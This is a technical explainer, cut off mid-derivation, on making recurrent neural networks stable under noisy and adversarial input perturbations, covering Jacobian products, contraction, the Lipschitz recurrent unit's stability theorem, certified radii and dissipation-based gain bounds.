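# Lipschitz constraints and noise injection for making recurrent neural networks stable under input perturbations

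## How a small input change travels through a recurrent network

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time. It carries a vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next, and this vector is its only memory of earlier inputs. Robotics, speech processing and industrial control all use such networks on inputs that contain errors. Because each hidden state feeds into the next, an error in one input also affects later states. Its effect can die out within a few steps, last until the end of the sequence, or grow until it swamps the signal.

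Lipschitz constraints and noise injection are two methods for keeping these errors small. A Lipschitz constraint limits how far the recurrence can stretch the distance between two hidden states. *Lipschitz Recurrent Neural Networks* (Erichson, Azencot and colleagues, 2020) presents a recurrent unit designed around such a limit. Noise injection adds random numbers to the hidden state during training but not afterwards. *Noisy Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lim, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2021) analyses and tests this method. Both methods act on the long product of matrices that carries a change in one input forward to the output.

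### The update, the task and the perturbations

The standard recurrent network computes its next hidden state as

h(t+1) = φ(W h(t) + U x(t) + b)

Here x(t) is the input at step t and h(t) is the hidden state. Training sets the matrices W and U and the vector b. The function φ is a fixed nonlinearity, usually tanh, applied to each entry of the vector separately. A linear output layer turns the hidden state into the output. In a classification task, the output has one score per class, and the prediction is the class with the highest score after the last step.

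In *A Simple Way to Initialize Recurrent Networks of Rectified Linear Units*, Le, Jaitly and Hinton (2015) compared recurrent networks on pixel-by-pixel MNIST, a common test of long memory. MNIST is a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The network receives the 784 pixels one at a time, starting at the top left corner, and has to identify the digit after the last one. A harder version presents the pixels in a random order that is the same for every image. The task is useful because the first pixel enters 784 steps before the decision, and in 2015 ordinary tanh networks failed at it.

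An input perturbation is a small change to the input sequence. It can be random or adversarial, meaning an attacker chose it to do the most harm. Lim and colleagues tested their networks with both kinds. White noise adds an independent Gaussian number to every pixel, as a poor sensor would. Salt-and-pepper noise imitates defective pixels by setting each pixel, with probability α, to either the largest or the smallest possible value with equal chance. At α = 0.1, this affects about 78 of the 784 pixels.

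The usual adversarial attacks start from the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel makes the classification worse. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), takes a single step that moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time and returning to the nearest permitted point whenever a step goes outside the permitted range. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) proposed PGD as the strongest attack that uses gradients alone. Both attacks search for a harmful perturbation, so one may exist even if they fail to find it.

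### A product of Jacobians

Suppose that only the input at step k changes, by a small vector δ. The next hidden state then changes by D(k)Uδ, where D(k) is a diagonal matrix that holds the slopes of φ at that step. All later inputs are the same as before, so from here on the change passes only from state to state. Each step multiplies it by the state Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the next hidden state with respect to the current one. For the standard network this matrix is J(t) = D(t)W. After T steps the change in the final hidden state is, to first order,

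J(T−1) · J(T−2) ⋯ J(k+1) · D(k)U · δ

If several inputs change, their contributions add up.

For the first of 784 inputs the product contains 783 state Jacobians. A product of that many ordinary numbers is close to zero if the numbers are a little below 1 and enormous if they are a little above, and products of matrices behave in much the same way. As *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) puts the condition, the product shrinks or grows exponentially with the number of steps, depending on whether the norm of D times the norm of W stays below or above 1. (The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector.)

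The same product of state Jacobians appears in training, when the algorithm sends the error at the end of the sequence back to an early input. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave the classic account of how gradients can then explode, or vanish so that the network cannot learn long-range connections. They proved that the product must vanish if W is below a certain size, with a threshold of 1 for tanh and 4 for the logistic sigmoid, whose slope never exceeds 1/4. Gradients can explode only if W is larger than this, and even then they may not. The paper states the threshold for the largest eigenvalue of W, but the proof requires it to apply to the norm of W, which can be much larger.

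The eigenvalues of the individual state Jacobians do not determine whether their product amplifies an error. Two matrices from a tutorial by Manchester, Revay and Wang (2021), *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning*, show this. One has the rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0), and the other has the rows (0, 0) and (2, 0.5). The largest eigenvalue of each is 0.5, so repeated multiplication by either one alone shrinks every vector toward zero. But each has a norm of about 2.06, and their product has an eigenvalue of 4. If a network's state Jacobian alternated between them, an error would double at every step on average.

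### Constants, stability and exponents

Several measures of sensitivity are in use, and authors sometimes slide from one to another. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. A recurrent update takes a state and an input, so it has two such constants. The constant in the state, L_h, compares two hidden states that receive the same input. The constant in the input, L_x, compares two inputs that arrive at the same hidden state. In the standard tanh network L_h is at most the norm of W and L_x at most the norm of U. Write d(t) for the distance between the clean and the perturbed hidden state, and δ(t) for the input perturbation at step t. Then

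d(t+1) ≤ L_h · d(t) + L_x · ‖δ(t)‖

Any tanh network with finite weights satisfies this inequality with finite constants, but that alone gives a very weak guarantee over a long sequence. With L_h = 1.1, the inequality allows an error in the first pixel to grow by a factor of 1.1^783, or about 10^32. The states of a tanh network lie between −1 and 1, so an actual error stops growing when it is as large as the states themselves, but by then it has overwhelmed the signal.

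Contraction is the stronger property that, under the same inputs, the distance between any two hidden states shrinks at each step to at most ρ times its previous value, for a fixed ρ below 1. *Contracting Neural Networks* (Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a one-step Lipschitz constant in the state of at most ρ, and allows distance to be measured in a weighted norm, which counts some directions more heavily than others. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0) can double a difference in its first step under ordinary distance, but it shrinks every difference to at most 0.71 of its size if the second coordinate counts four times as much as the first.

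In ordinary distance, a difference in such a network may grow briefly before it fades. *BoBDeLaN* (Schulze, Shenoy and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robot control, therefore writes the condition as d(t) ≤ K ρ^t d(0), with a constant K of at least 1. The paper also points out that contraction alone does not measure how sensitive a network is to different inputs. For example, the network h(t+1) = 0.5·h(t) + 1000·x(t) contracts quickly but multiplies every input error by 1000 when it arrives.

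The input-output gain, which is the Lipschitz constant of the whole network from the full input sequence to the output, measures how much an input change can affect the output. Manchester and colleagues define it over all outputs. When two runs start from the same hidden state, the summed squared differences between their output sequences may be at most γ² times those between their input sequences. Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, count only the last output, which suits classification, and include errors in the initial state.

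Contraction and a finite L_x together bound the gain. Replacing L_h with ρ in the inequality above and applying it repeatedly shows that an error j steps before the last input contributes at most ρ^j · L_x times its original size to the change in the final hidden state. If the perturbation to the whole sequence has Euclidean norm r, the final hidden state moves by at most L_x · r / √(1−ρ²). If the perturbation is at most ε at each step, the final state moves by at most L_x · ε / (1−ρ). Neither bound depends on the length of the sequence. But contraction also makes the effect of important early inputs fade at the same rate as the effect of early errors.

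A recurrent network can remain stable even if its repeated block expands distances, provided that the rest of the update shrinks them enough. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (2026) covers networks that apply one block many times and mix the original input back in with weight β at each pass. Each pass multiplies the existing error in the state by at most (1−β)L, where L is the block's Lipschitz constant. With L = 1.5 and β = 0.5, this factor is 0.75, and the error in the state never exceeds twice the error in the input.

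An equilibrium is a state that the update leaves unchanged. Under the standard definition, which Erichson and colleagues use, it is exponentially stable if, from every starting state, the distance to it falls at least as fast as a constant times e^(−λt), for some positive λ. Exponential stability therefore compares a trajectory with the equilibrium, while contraction compares any two trajectories that receive the same input. The two properties coincide for linear networks, as Manchester and colleagues note, but not for nonlinear ones.

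With zero input, the recurrence h(t+1) = 0.5·h(t)·cos(10·h(t)) + x(t) is exponentially stable at zero, because the state at least halves in size at every step. With a constant input of about 1.1, it has an equilibrium at h = 1.1, where the slope of the update is 5.5. The distance between two states close to that point grows more than fivefold in one step. A proof of stability with zero input therefore does not rule out instability when there is input.

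The Lyapunov exponent is an average growth rate along a single trajectory. Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021), in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, define the largest one as the limit of (1/T) · log ‖J(T−1) ⋯ J(0)‖ as the sequence length T grows. Nearby trajectories separate exponentially if it is positive and merge if it is negative. A network has one exponent for each dimension of its hidden state, and *Gradient Flossing* (2023) uses the whole set to describe the directions in which perturbations grow or shrink. Mikhaeil and colleagues proved that the product of Jacobians vanishes when the network settles into a stable resting point or cycle, and explodes for almost every trajectory when the network is chaotic. Their proof covers standard recurrent networks as well as the LSTM and the GRU, whose gates regulate what enters and leaves the memory.

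A contracting network has exponents of at most log ρ on every trajectory. But a negative exponent does not show that a network is contracting, because it describes only infinitely small changes around one trajectory. Pascanu and colleagues discuss a network with a single hidden unit and a recurrent weight of 5. With the logistic sigmoid and a bias of −2.5, this unit has two stable resting points, near 1.78 and −1.78, and each attracts every state on its own side of zero. Two copies started at 0.001 and −0.001 are 3.55 apart within about fifty steps, although both trajectories have a negative exponent and the state Jacobian is only 0.62 at both resting points.

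An exponent of zero rules out exponential growth in sensitivity, but it doesn't guarantee that sensitivity stays bounded. Katende (2025) points out in *A Learning Stability Profile for Finite-Dimensional Learning Dynamics* that sensitivity growing as a power of the sequence length also has an exponent of zero.

### A network with a single number as its state

All of these quantities have exact values in the simplest possible recurrent network:

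h(t+1) = a·h(t) + x(t)

The scalar linear network h_t = a h_{t-1} + x_t has state Jacobian a. For positive a, its one-step Lipschitz constant is a in the state and 1 in the input, and its Lyapunov exponent is log a. Starting from zero, the state after 784 steps is the sum of all the inputs, each multiplied by a^k, where k is the number of steps since that input arrived. The newest input has weight 1 and the first has weight a^783.

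These weights give two gains, depending on how the perturbation is limited. If its total l2 size (the square root of the sum of its squares) is fixed, the worst perturbation changes the input at each step in proportion to that step's weight, and the gain is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If the limit applies to each step separately, the worst perturbation pushes every input as far as possible in the same direction, and the gain is the sum of the weights.

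| a | Influence of the first input | Gain, perturbation of bounded total (l2) size | Gain, perturbation bounded at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 10^−36 | 2.3 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.0004 | 7.1 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.46 | 19.9 | 544 |
| 1 | 1 | 28 | 784 |
| 1.01 | about 2,400 | about 17,000 | about 244,000 |

Raising the recurrent weight a from 0.999 to 1.01, a change of about one per cent, increases the gain for perturbations of bounded total size by a factor of nearly 900. The values of a at the top of the table give small gains but leave the network with almost no memory of the first pixel. At a = 0.9, an input loses nine tenths of its influence within 22 steps, which is less than one row of an MNIST image.

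Many designs for long memory aim near a = 1. Le and colleagues started their networks with W equal to the identity matrix, so that each step copies the old state and adds the new input. No single error grows in such a network, but errors accumulate, and the two gains grow as √T and T, where T is the sequence length. Hamelbeck and Schiffer note that if a network amplifies perturbations, no bound on the gain can hold for all sequence lengths. There is no such bound at a = 1 either, though the gain grows far more slowly. If the gain is measured over all 784 outputs, as Manchester and colleagues define it, it is about 500 at a = 1 instead of 28.

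The two gain columns also show how differently random noise and attacks affect the final state. White noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel moves the final state by a random amount whose standard deviation is 0.1 times the gain in the third column, or 2.8 at a = 1. An FGSM attack that moves each pixel by 0.1 has the same total length as typical noise of this strength. But the gradient in this network has the same sign for every pixel, so all the changes push the final state in the same direction and move it by 78.4, the most possible when each pixel can change by at most 0.1. Good accuracy under white noise is therefore weak evidence of good accuracy under attacks of the same size.

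### From the gain to a certified radius

A bound on the gain can be used to prove that no perturbation below a certain size, called the certified radius, changes the prediction. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) developed this argument for non-recurrent image classifiers in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, but it applies to any classifier with a known gain.

Let the network have gain L, and let the margin M be the difference between the score of the correct class and the highest score of any other class. A perturbation of length r moves the vector of scores by at most L·r. The lead of the correct class over one rival is the difference of two entries of this vector. The most damaging movement lowers the one and raises the other by equal amounts, and a movement of length s can then reduce the lead by √2·s. So the lead falls by at most √2·L·r, and it stays positive as long as

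r < M / (√2 · L)

For a margin of 2 and a gain of 28, the certified radius is 2 / (1.414 × 28), or about 0.05. White noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on 784 pixels has a length of about 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, roughly 55 times the certified radius. A certificate of this size therefore does not cover the noise routinely added to inputs in the experiments.

The factor of 55 exaggerates the danger, however, because white noise is spread over 784 directions and its component in the most harmful direction is only about 0.1. For a linear network, the fair comparison is therefore 0.1 against 0.05. If the bound is exact, the noise changes the correct class's lead over its closest rival by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 4, which overturns a lead of 2 in roughly three cases out of ten.

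The exact gain L is impractical to compute for most networks, so the formula has to use an upper bound, which makes the certified radius smaller than necessary. For an image network without special training, the upper bound that Tsuzuku and colleagues computed was about 40 times the steepest slope their search found.

Lim and colleagues derived a radius specifically for recurrent networks. Its denominator sums the norms of the products of state Jacobians over all steps, taking each norm at its largest value over the range of possible inputs. The radius is large when these products are small, so robustness depends directly on the dynamics of the hidden state. The sum is conservative. For the scalar network with a = 1, it is 784, while the exact gain for perturbations of bounded total length is 28, so the guaranteed radius is 28 times smaller than it could be.

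## The Lipschitz recurrent unit

In the scalar network with a = 1, an error in the state neither grows nor fades. For a vector hidden state, the matrices with this property are the orthogonal ones, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their lengths. Unitary matrices do the same for complex vectors. In *Unitary Evolution Recurrent Neural Networks*, Arjovsky, Shah and Bengio (2015) built a recurrent network on a unitary matrix so that gradients would neither explode nor vanish. In *AntisymmetricRNN*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2019) sought the same balance using a differential equation whose solutions rotate. Erichson and colleagues responded to both designs with the Lipschitz recurrent unit, which adds a linear term that can shrink or stretch the state as well as rotate it.

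### Recurrences that preserve length

An ordinary training step would make a unitary matrix non-unitary. Arjovsky and colleagues avoided this by writing the matrix as a product of simple unitary factors (diagonal matrices of phases, reflections, a permutation, a Fourier transform and its inverse), so that every setting of the parameters gives a unitary matrix. According to *Kronecker Recurrent Units* (Jose, Cisse and Fleuret, 2017), the product has 7N parameters for N hidden units and takes time proportional to N log N to apply. With 128 units, that is 896 parameters, whereas the set of all unitary matrices of this size has 16,384 dimensions. Jose and colleagues call the construction fast but inflexible. A unitary matrix also preserves the length of every vector, including any error, and they count this retention of noise among the construction's faults.

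The tanh nonlinearity makes the state decay even when the weight matrix is orthogonal. Chang and colleagues ran two-unit networks of the form h(t+1) = tanh(W h(t)) for 50 steps from three starting points. When W was orthogonal, whether a rotation or a reflection, all the states converged to zero, because the slope of tanh is below 1 everywhere except at zero. In the one-unit network h(t+1) = tanh(h(t)), a state of 0.5 falls to about 0.04 after 783 steps, and a small error in that starting state shrinks to less than a thousandth of its size.

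The unitary network uses a different nonlinearity, modReLU, which adds a trained number to the magnitude of each complex entry and keeps its phase. If that number is positive, modReLU can push nearby states apart. With a value of 0.1, two states just on either side of zero end up 0.2 apart. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) still presents the norm-preserving step as the reason to prefer unitary networks to gated ones, but only the matrix is guaranteed to preserve the norm.

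### A network that rotates

Chang and colleagues began with a hidden state that changes continuously in time, at a rate f(h). The Euler method approximates such a system in small steps of size η, replacing h by h + η f(h), and the result is a recurrent network. They chose the equation

dh/dt = tanh((W − Wᵀ)h + Vx + b)

The matrix K = W − Wᵀ is antisymmetric (Kᵀ = −K), so hᵀKh = 0 for every h. In the linear equation dh/dt = Kh, the velocity is therefore always perpendicular to the state h, which circles the origin at a constant distance.

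With tanh included, the Jacobian of the right-hand side is D(t)K, where D(t) again holds the slopes of tanh. Its eigenvalues are still purely imaginary. If D(t)Kv = λv, then multiplying on the left by v\*D(t)⁻¹ gives v\*Kv = λ·v\*D(t)⁻¹v. Since v\*Kv is imaginary because K is antisymmetric, and v\*D(t)⁻¹v is positive, λ is imaginary. Chang and colleagues wanted real parts near zero because positive ones make errors grow and clearly negative ones make the network forget.

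Without input, the state of such a network moves in closed loops. *Generative System Dynamics in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) proves this for two units, where K has the rows (0, −ω) and (ω, 0). The quantity log(cosh ωh₁ · cosh ωh₂) stays constant along every trajectory, so every orbit is closed.

A changing input can break this pattern. Take ω = 1 and suppose that the input holds the two tanh slopes at 1/4 and 1. Over a quarter turn, which takes a time of π, a small difference (1, 0) between two states becomes (0, 2). If the input then swaps the slopes, the next quarter turn changes the difference to (−4, 0). If the input keeps swapping them after each quarter turn, the difference keeps doubling, although the Jacobian has the eigenvalues ±i/2 at every moment. As with the two alternating matrices of Manchester and colleagues, the eigenvalues at each step do not determine how the product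 behaves. Erichson and colleagues accordingly describe the guarantee for the antisymmetric network as local.

The Euler method adds another instability. An eigenvalue iω becomes 1 + iηω after one step, and its magnitude, √(1 + η²ω²), always exceeds 1. In a simulation with ω = 2 and η = 0.1, Chang and colleagues saw the trajectories spiral slowly outward. Close to the origin, they grow by a factor of 1.0198 per step, which in a purely linear network would compound to nearly five million over 784 steps.

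To fix this, they subtracted a small number γ, which they call diffusion, from the diagonal of K. With γ = 0.15, the trajectory kept a constant distance from the origin. The step still expands small states by a factor of 1.005, and the state settles where the flatter slope of tanh offsets this expansion. A γ just above 0.2 would remove the expansion entirely.

Chang and colleagues also trained networks on images followed by long stretches of noise and computed the eigenvalues of the whole product of Jacobians. The antisymmetric network's eigenvalues stayed centred near 1 over a broad range of γ, while an LSTM's quickly approached zero as the sequence became longer. Large values of γ made the antisymmetric network's gradients vanish too.

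Erichson and colleagues object mainly to what such a network cannot represent. An antisymmetric matrix for 128 units has 8,128 free entries, fewer than half of the 16,384 in a full matrix, and it can describe oscillation but not growth or decay. A purely symmetric matrix is also restrictive. They prove that a distance-preserving change of coordinates makes it diagonal, leaving only a separate growth or decay rate for each coordinate. A general recurrent matrix therefore needs both a symmetric and an antisymmetric part. *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks* (2026) applies the same division to trained networks, where the symmetric part of the weights moves the state downhill on an energy landscape and the antisymmetric part encodes rotation.

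### The equation and its two discretizations

The Lipschitz RNN has the form

dh/dt = Ah + tanh(Wh + Ux + b),  y = Dh

The output matrix D is fixed after training and is unrelated to the slopes D(t). "Lipschitz" in the unit's name refers to the tanh term, which, as in the standard network, can stretch a change in the state by a factor of at most ‖W‖, the norm of W.

The linear term matters most when the units saturate. For large positive or negative arguments, tanh is almost flat, so the W term barely responds to a change in the state. An error in the state then stays almost constant in the antisymmetric network, whereas in the Lipschitz RNN, A still acts on it. If A pulls every state inward, it also keeps the hidden state bounded, because each entry of the tanh term lies between −1 and 1.

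The Euler version updates the state by

h(t+1) = h(t) + η[A h(t) + tanh(W h(t) + U x(t) + b)]

Lim and colleagues write the unit's state Jacobian as I + η(A + D(t)W). When the step size η is small, this Jacobian is close to the identity from the start.

The other version uses the midpoint method. It first takes half an Euler step, to h′ = h(t) + (η/2)[A h(t) + tanh(W h(t) + U x(t) + b)]. It then evaluates the right-hand side of the equation at h′ and uses that rate for the full step from h(t). This takes about twice as much computation but follows rotations far more closely. For the rotation with ω = 2 and η = 0.1, the false growth over 784 linear steps drops from a factor of nearly five million to 1.17. In the experiments of Erichson and colleagues, the choice of method made little difference to accuracy on digits, probably because they used a smaller step, 0.03.

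### The stability theorem

A preliminary version of the paper stated that an equilibrium is stable whenever all eigenvalues of A have negative real parts. This condition is not sufficient, as the single unit dh/dt = −0.5h + tanh(2h) shows. Its linear coefficient is negative, but tanh(2h) is approximately 2h near zero, so small errors there grow at a net rate of 1.5.

The published Theorem 1 brings W into the condition. It uses the symmetric part of A, defined as A_sym = ½(A + Aᵀ), which determines how fast the linear term changes lengths. Take an equilibrium under some fixed input. The theorem guarantees that it is globally exponentially stable if all eigenvalues of A_sym are negative, W is invertible, and one of two further conditions holds:

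- (a) the smallest absolute eigenvalue of A_sym exceeds ‖W‖; or
- (b) the nonlinearity never decreases, W + Wᵀ is negative definite, and AᵀW + WᵀA is positive definite.

(A symmetric matrix P is positive definite if vᵀPv is positive for every nonzero v, and negative definite if it is always negative.)

The proof of case (a) needs only a few lines. Let two copies of the network receive the same input, let d be the difference between their states, and let Δ be the difference between their tanh terms. Then

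dd/dt = Ad + Δ, with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ‖W‖·‖d‖

The squared length of d changes at the rate 2dᵀAd + 2dᵀΔ. In the first term only the symmetric part of A counts, because the antisymmetric part contributes zero. That term is at most 2λ‖d‖², where λ is the largest eigenvalue of A_sym. The second is at most 2‖W‖·‖d‖². With g = λ + ‖W‖, this gives

‖d(t)‖ ≤ e^(gt) ‖d(0)‖

In case (a), g is negative, which means the linear term pulls the two states together faster than the nonlinear term can drive them apart. Setting one of the states to the equilibrium proves the theorem for this case.

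The argument proves more than the theorem states. It establishes contraction because it compares any two trajectories and allows their shared input to vary. It also bounds the growth of differences when g is positive. The stability theorem of Lim and colleagues gives the same upper limit on the growth rate when the noise is set to zero.

For the discrete network, the same calculation adds a term for the length of the step. Each Euler step multiplies a difference by at most

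√(1 + 2ηg + η²(‖A‖ + ‖W‖)²)

If this number is below 1, it serves as the contraction factor ρ. A negative g guarantees this only if the step η is small enough. For A = −I and ‖W‖ = 0.5, g is −0.5 and η must be below 0.44. With η = 0.03, the factor is 0.986, which over 783 steps reduces a difference to about 0.000015 of its original size. A network that satisfies case (a) by this margin therefore retains almost no trace of the first pixel by the end of an MNIST image.

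Case (b) puts no limit on the size of W. It covers networks whose nonlinear term also pulls inward, such as dh/dt = −0.1h + tanh(−5h), which fails condition (a) by a wide margin. For a single unit, case (b) requires only that both coefficients be negative. With more units, the third requirement ensures that A and W act in sufficiently similar directions.

If W is symmetric, the proof uses −dᵀWd as a positive measure of the squared difference. Its rate of change is −dᵀ(AᵀW + WA)d − 2(Wd)ᵀΔ. The first term is negative by assumption. The second cannot be positive because tanh is increasing, so each entry of Δ has the same sign as the corresponding entry of Wd. This argument also works for any two trajectories under the same varying input.

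That extension fails when W is not symmetric. Let A = −0.01·I, and let W be the two-unit rotation matrix from the earlier example minus 0.01·I. These matrices meet all the conditions of case (b), but an input that keeps swapping the tanh slopes between 1/4 and 1 nearly doubles a difference between hidden states with every quarter turn. Case (b) covers only equilibria under a constant input, and when a network reads an image pixel by pixel, its input never stays constant for long.

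### Controlling the spectrum with β and γ

Erichson and colleagues build A from an unrestricted trainable matrix M:

A = (1 − β)(M + Mᵀ) + β(M − Mᵀ) − γI

The same formula gives W from a second matrix. β, which lies between 0.5 and 1, sets the balance between the symmetric and antisymmetric parts. At β = 0.5, the formula for A reduces to M − γI, an ordinary matrix with a shifted diagonal. At β = 1, the symmetric part of M drops out, and all eigenvalues of A have real part −γ. Increasing γ shifts the whole spectrum to the left, which makes the decay faster.

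The range of the real parts follows directly from the formula. The antisymmetric part disappears when A is averaged with its transpose, which leaves

A_sym = 2(1 − β)M_sym − γI, where M_sym = ½(M + Mᵀ)

If v is an eigenvector of A with length 1, the real part of its eigenvalue equals v\*A_sym v. It must therefore lie between the smallest and the largest eigenvalue of A_sym:

2(1 − β)λ_min(M_sym) − γ ≤ Re λ(A) ≤ 2(1 − β)λ_max(M_sym) − γ

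Proposition 1 in the published paper gives this interval with (1 − β) where it appears to need 2(1 − β). For the 1×1 matrix M = 1, with β = 0.75 and γ = 0.001, the formula for A gives 0.25·2 − 0.001 = 0.499, but the published interval is the single point 0.249. The preliminary version defined M_sym as M + Mᵀ, without the factor of 1/2, which makes (1 − β) the correct coefficient. The correction does not change the roles of β and γ, but it doubles how far the real parts can spread.

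For any β below 1, some M produces any given matrix A, because training can enlarge the symmetric part of M to compensate for the small factor multiplying it. Training can cancel γ in the same way. At β = 0.75, adding 0.002 to the diagonal of M offsets a γ of 0.001. β still affects where training starts and how fast the symmetric part changes compared with the antisymmetric part.

### The published settings at the start of training

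To classify digits with 128 hidden units, Erichson and colleagues used β = 0.75, γ = 0.001 and a step size of 0.03. They drew the initial entries of M from a normal distribution with mean zero and σ = 0.1/128, which the paper calls the variance. Random-matrix theory gives a good estimate of the resulting spectrum.

Averaging M with its transpose halves the variance of the off-diagonal entries, so their standard deviation is √(0.1/256), or about 0.020. The largest eigenvalue of such a symmetric random matrix is close to 2√N times that standard deviation, which is 0.447 here. Multiplying by 2(1 − β) = 0.5 and subtracting γ gives a largest eigenvalue of about +0.22 for A_sym. Both cases of Theorem 1 require this eigenvalue to be negative, so the network does not seem to meet the theorem's condition when training begins.

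The numbers become much smaller if σ was in fact the standard deviation:

| At the start of training | σ as variance | σ as standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue of A_sym | +0.22 | +0.005 |
| Norm of W | 0.71 | 0.020 |
| Growth-rate bound g | 0.93 | 0.025 |
| Bound on growth over one image | about 3 billion | 1.8 |

Another of the paper's experiments, character-level text prediction, makes the second reading more likely. Its listed settings are 750 units, β = 0.8, γ = 0.5 for A, a step of 0.1 and σ = 12/256. If σ were the variance, some eigenvalues of A would have imaginary parts near 13, and each Euler step would multiply the state's components in the corresponding directions by about 1.6. Over the 150 steps of a training sequence, those components would grow by a factor of roughly 10^31, making training impossible. If σ is the standard deviation, the linear part of the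 same network is stable.

The largest eigenvalue of A_sym is positive under either reading of σ. To satisfy case (a) with the initial matrices, γ for A would have to exceed 0.93 if σ is the variance and 0.026 if it is the standard deviation, but the published value is 0.001. A larger γ weakens the network's memory, most of all in saturated units, where only A acts. If σ is the variance, a γ of 0.93 would shrink every difference among saturated units by a factor of more than ten million over an image, whereas the published γ, acting alone, shrinks a difference by only about 2 per cent.

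### Drift during training

Since β and γ do not confine the matrices, any lasting stability depends on how training changes A and W. Lemma 2 of the published paper proves that one gradient-descent step of size δ changes the eigenvalues of their symmetric parts by an amount of order δ(1 − β)². The factor (1 − β) is squared because it weakens the effect of M's symmetric part on the loss, which makes the gradient smaller, and then weakens the effect of the resulting change in M on A. By this measure, raising β from 0.5 to 0.75 makes the eigenvalues change four times more slowly.

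The lemma gives a weak numerical guarantee. Its constant contains the exponential of (‖A‖ + ‖W‖) times the sequence duration, and this exponential is about 10^14 for the larger initial matrices. The lemma also describes plain gradient descent, whereas the digit experiments used Adam, which rescales each parameter's gradient and so largely removes the first of the two factors. Adam's first step moves nearly every entry of M by the learning rate, which was 0.003 in these experiments. If the directions of these moves were random, that step alone could shift the largest eigenvalue of A_sym by about 0.02, or twenty times γ.

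In the appendix, Erichson and colleagues plotted the largest real part of the eigenvalues of A, and of W, while networks with different β trained on ordered digits. With higher β, the eigenvalues moved less and the networks spent more of training in what Erichson and colleagues identify as the stable region of case (b). This is some direct evidence that the construction keeps the dynamics near the boundary, though training can still cross it.

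The plotted condition is also weaker than the theorem's. The eigenvalues of A can all have negative real parts without A_sym being negative definite. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, 10) and (0, −1) has only the eigenvalue −1, but its symmetric part has an eigenvalue of +4. The plot also does not show whether the condition on AᵀW + WᵀA holds.

The preliminary version compares networks trained with different learning rates and batch sizes. Those whose A acquired eigenvalues with positive real parts learned nothing useful, while those whose eigenvalues kept negative real parts classified well. Large learning rates may have caused both the instability and the failure to learn, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of stability. It does suggest that successful training tends to produce stable networks even without a constraint.

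### What 784 small steps still guarantee

If g is positive, stability can't be guaranteed for sequences of every length, but an MNIST image has only 784 pixels. With a step of 0.03, they span 23.5 units of time in the differential equation. Over that time, a difference between two states can grow by a factor of at most e^(23.5g), apart from a small correction for the Euler steps. This factor is about 10.5 for g = 0.1 and 1.8 for g = 0.025, the estimate for the smaller initial matrices. At initialization, the network with those matrices therefore can't amplify a difference much over one image, even though it fails the conditions of Theorem 1.

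The bound of three billion for the larger matrices is far too pessimistic, because it assumes that A and W have their worst-case effect at every step. If all the tanh slopes are 1, the Jacobian of the differential equation is A + W, and random-matrix theory puts the largest real part of its eigenvalues near 0.1. A perturbation in the fastest-growing direction would then grow roughly tenfold over an image. This estimate is for a typical network and does not bound the growth for an input chosen to exploit changing slopes.

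Errors in the input enter through U. An error of at most ε at every step moves the final hidden state by no more than about

‖U‖ · ε · (e^(23.5g) − 1)/g

For g = 0.025 this is 32·‖U‖·ε, and for g = 0.1 it is 95·‖U‖·ε. The output layer multiplies the result by up to ‖D‖. Neither β nor γ restricts U or D, and multiplying D by ten makes the input-output gain ten times as large without affecting any condition in Theorem 1. The unit therefore doesn't enforce the Lipschitz bound that its name suggests. To obtain a bound, one must measure the four matrices after training, whereas recurrences with a prescribed gain restrict them jointly from the beginning. Erichson and colleagues report better accuracy under noise, but this is an experimental finding about trained networks and doesn't follow from Theorem 1.

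## Networks with a guaranteed Lipschitz bound

A recurrent network in a control system may need a guaranteed limit on its input-output gain before training. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *A Convex Parameterization of Robust Recurrent Neural Networks*, derived conditions on the weights that enforce such a limit throughout training. In the Lipschitz recurrent unit, a larger output matrix raises the gain without violating any condition of Theorem 1. The conditions of Revay and colleagues constrain the input and output matrices as well as the recurrence, so a larger output matrix cannot push the gain past the limit. Their derivation uses control theory and starts from a single inequality about pairs of trajectories.

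### A budget for differences

Run two copies of the network on different inputs, and write Δx(t), Δh(t) and Δy(t) for the differences between their inputs, hidden states and outputs at step t. A positive definite matrix P defines a squared distance between the two hidden states, V(t) = Δh(t)ᵀPΔh(t), which can count some directions more heavily than others. The network satisfies the incremental dissipation inequality with gain L if, for every pair of runs and every step,

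V(t+1) − V(t) ≤ L²·‖Δx(t)‖² − ‖Δy(t)‖²

V acts as a store. An input difference can add at most L² times its squared size, and an output difference has to draw its own squared size from what is there. Adding up the inequality from step 0 to step T cancels every V except the first and the last. Since V(T+1) cannot be negative, what remains is

Σ‖Δy(t)‖² ≤ L²·Σ‖Δx(t)‖² + V(0)

If both copies start from the same hidden state, V(0) is zero and L bounds the gain for sequences of any length.

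The scalar network h(t+1) = a·h(t) + x(t), with the state as its output and a between 0 and 1, shows how to find P and L. Choose V = Δh²/(1−a) and L = 1/(1−a). The right-hand side of the dissipation inequality then exceeds the left by exactly

a·(Δh − Δx/(1−a))²

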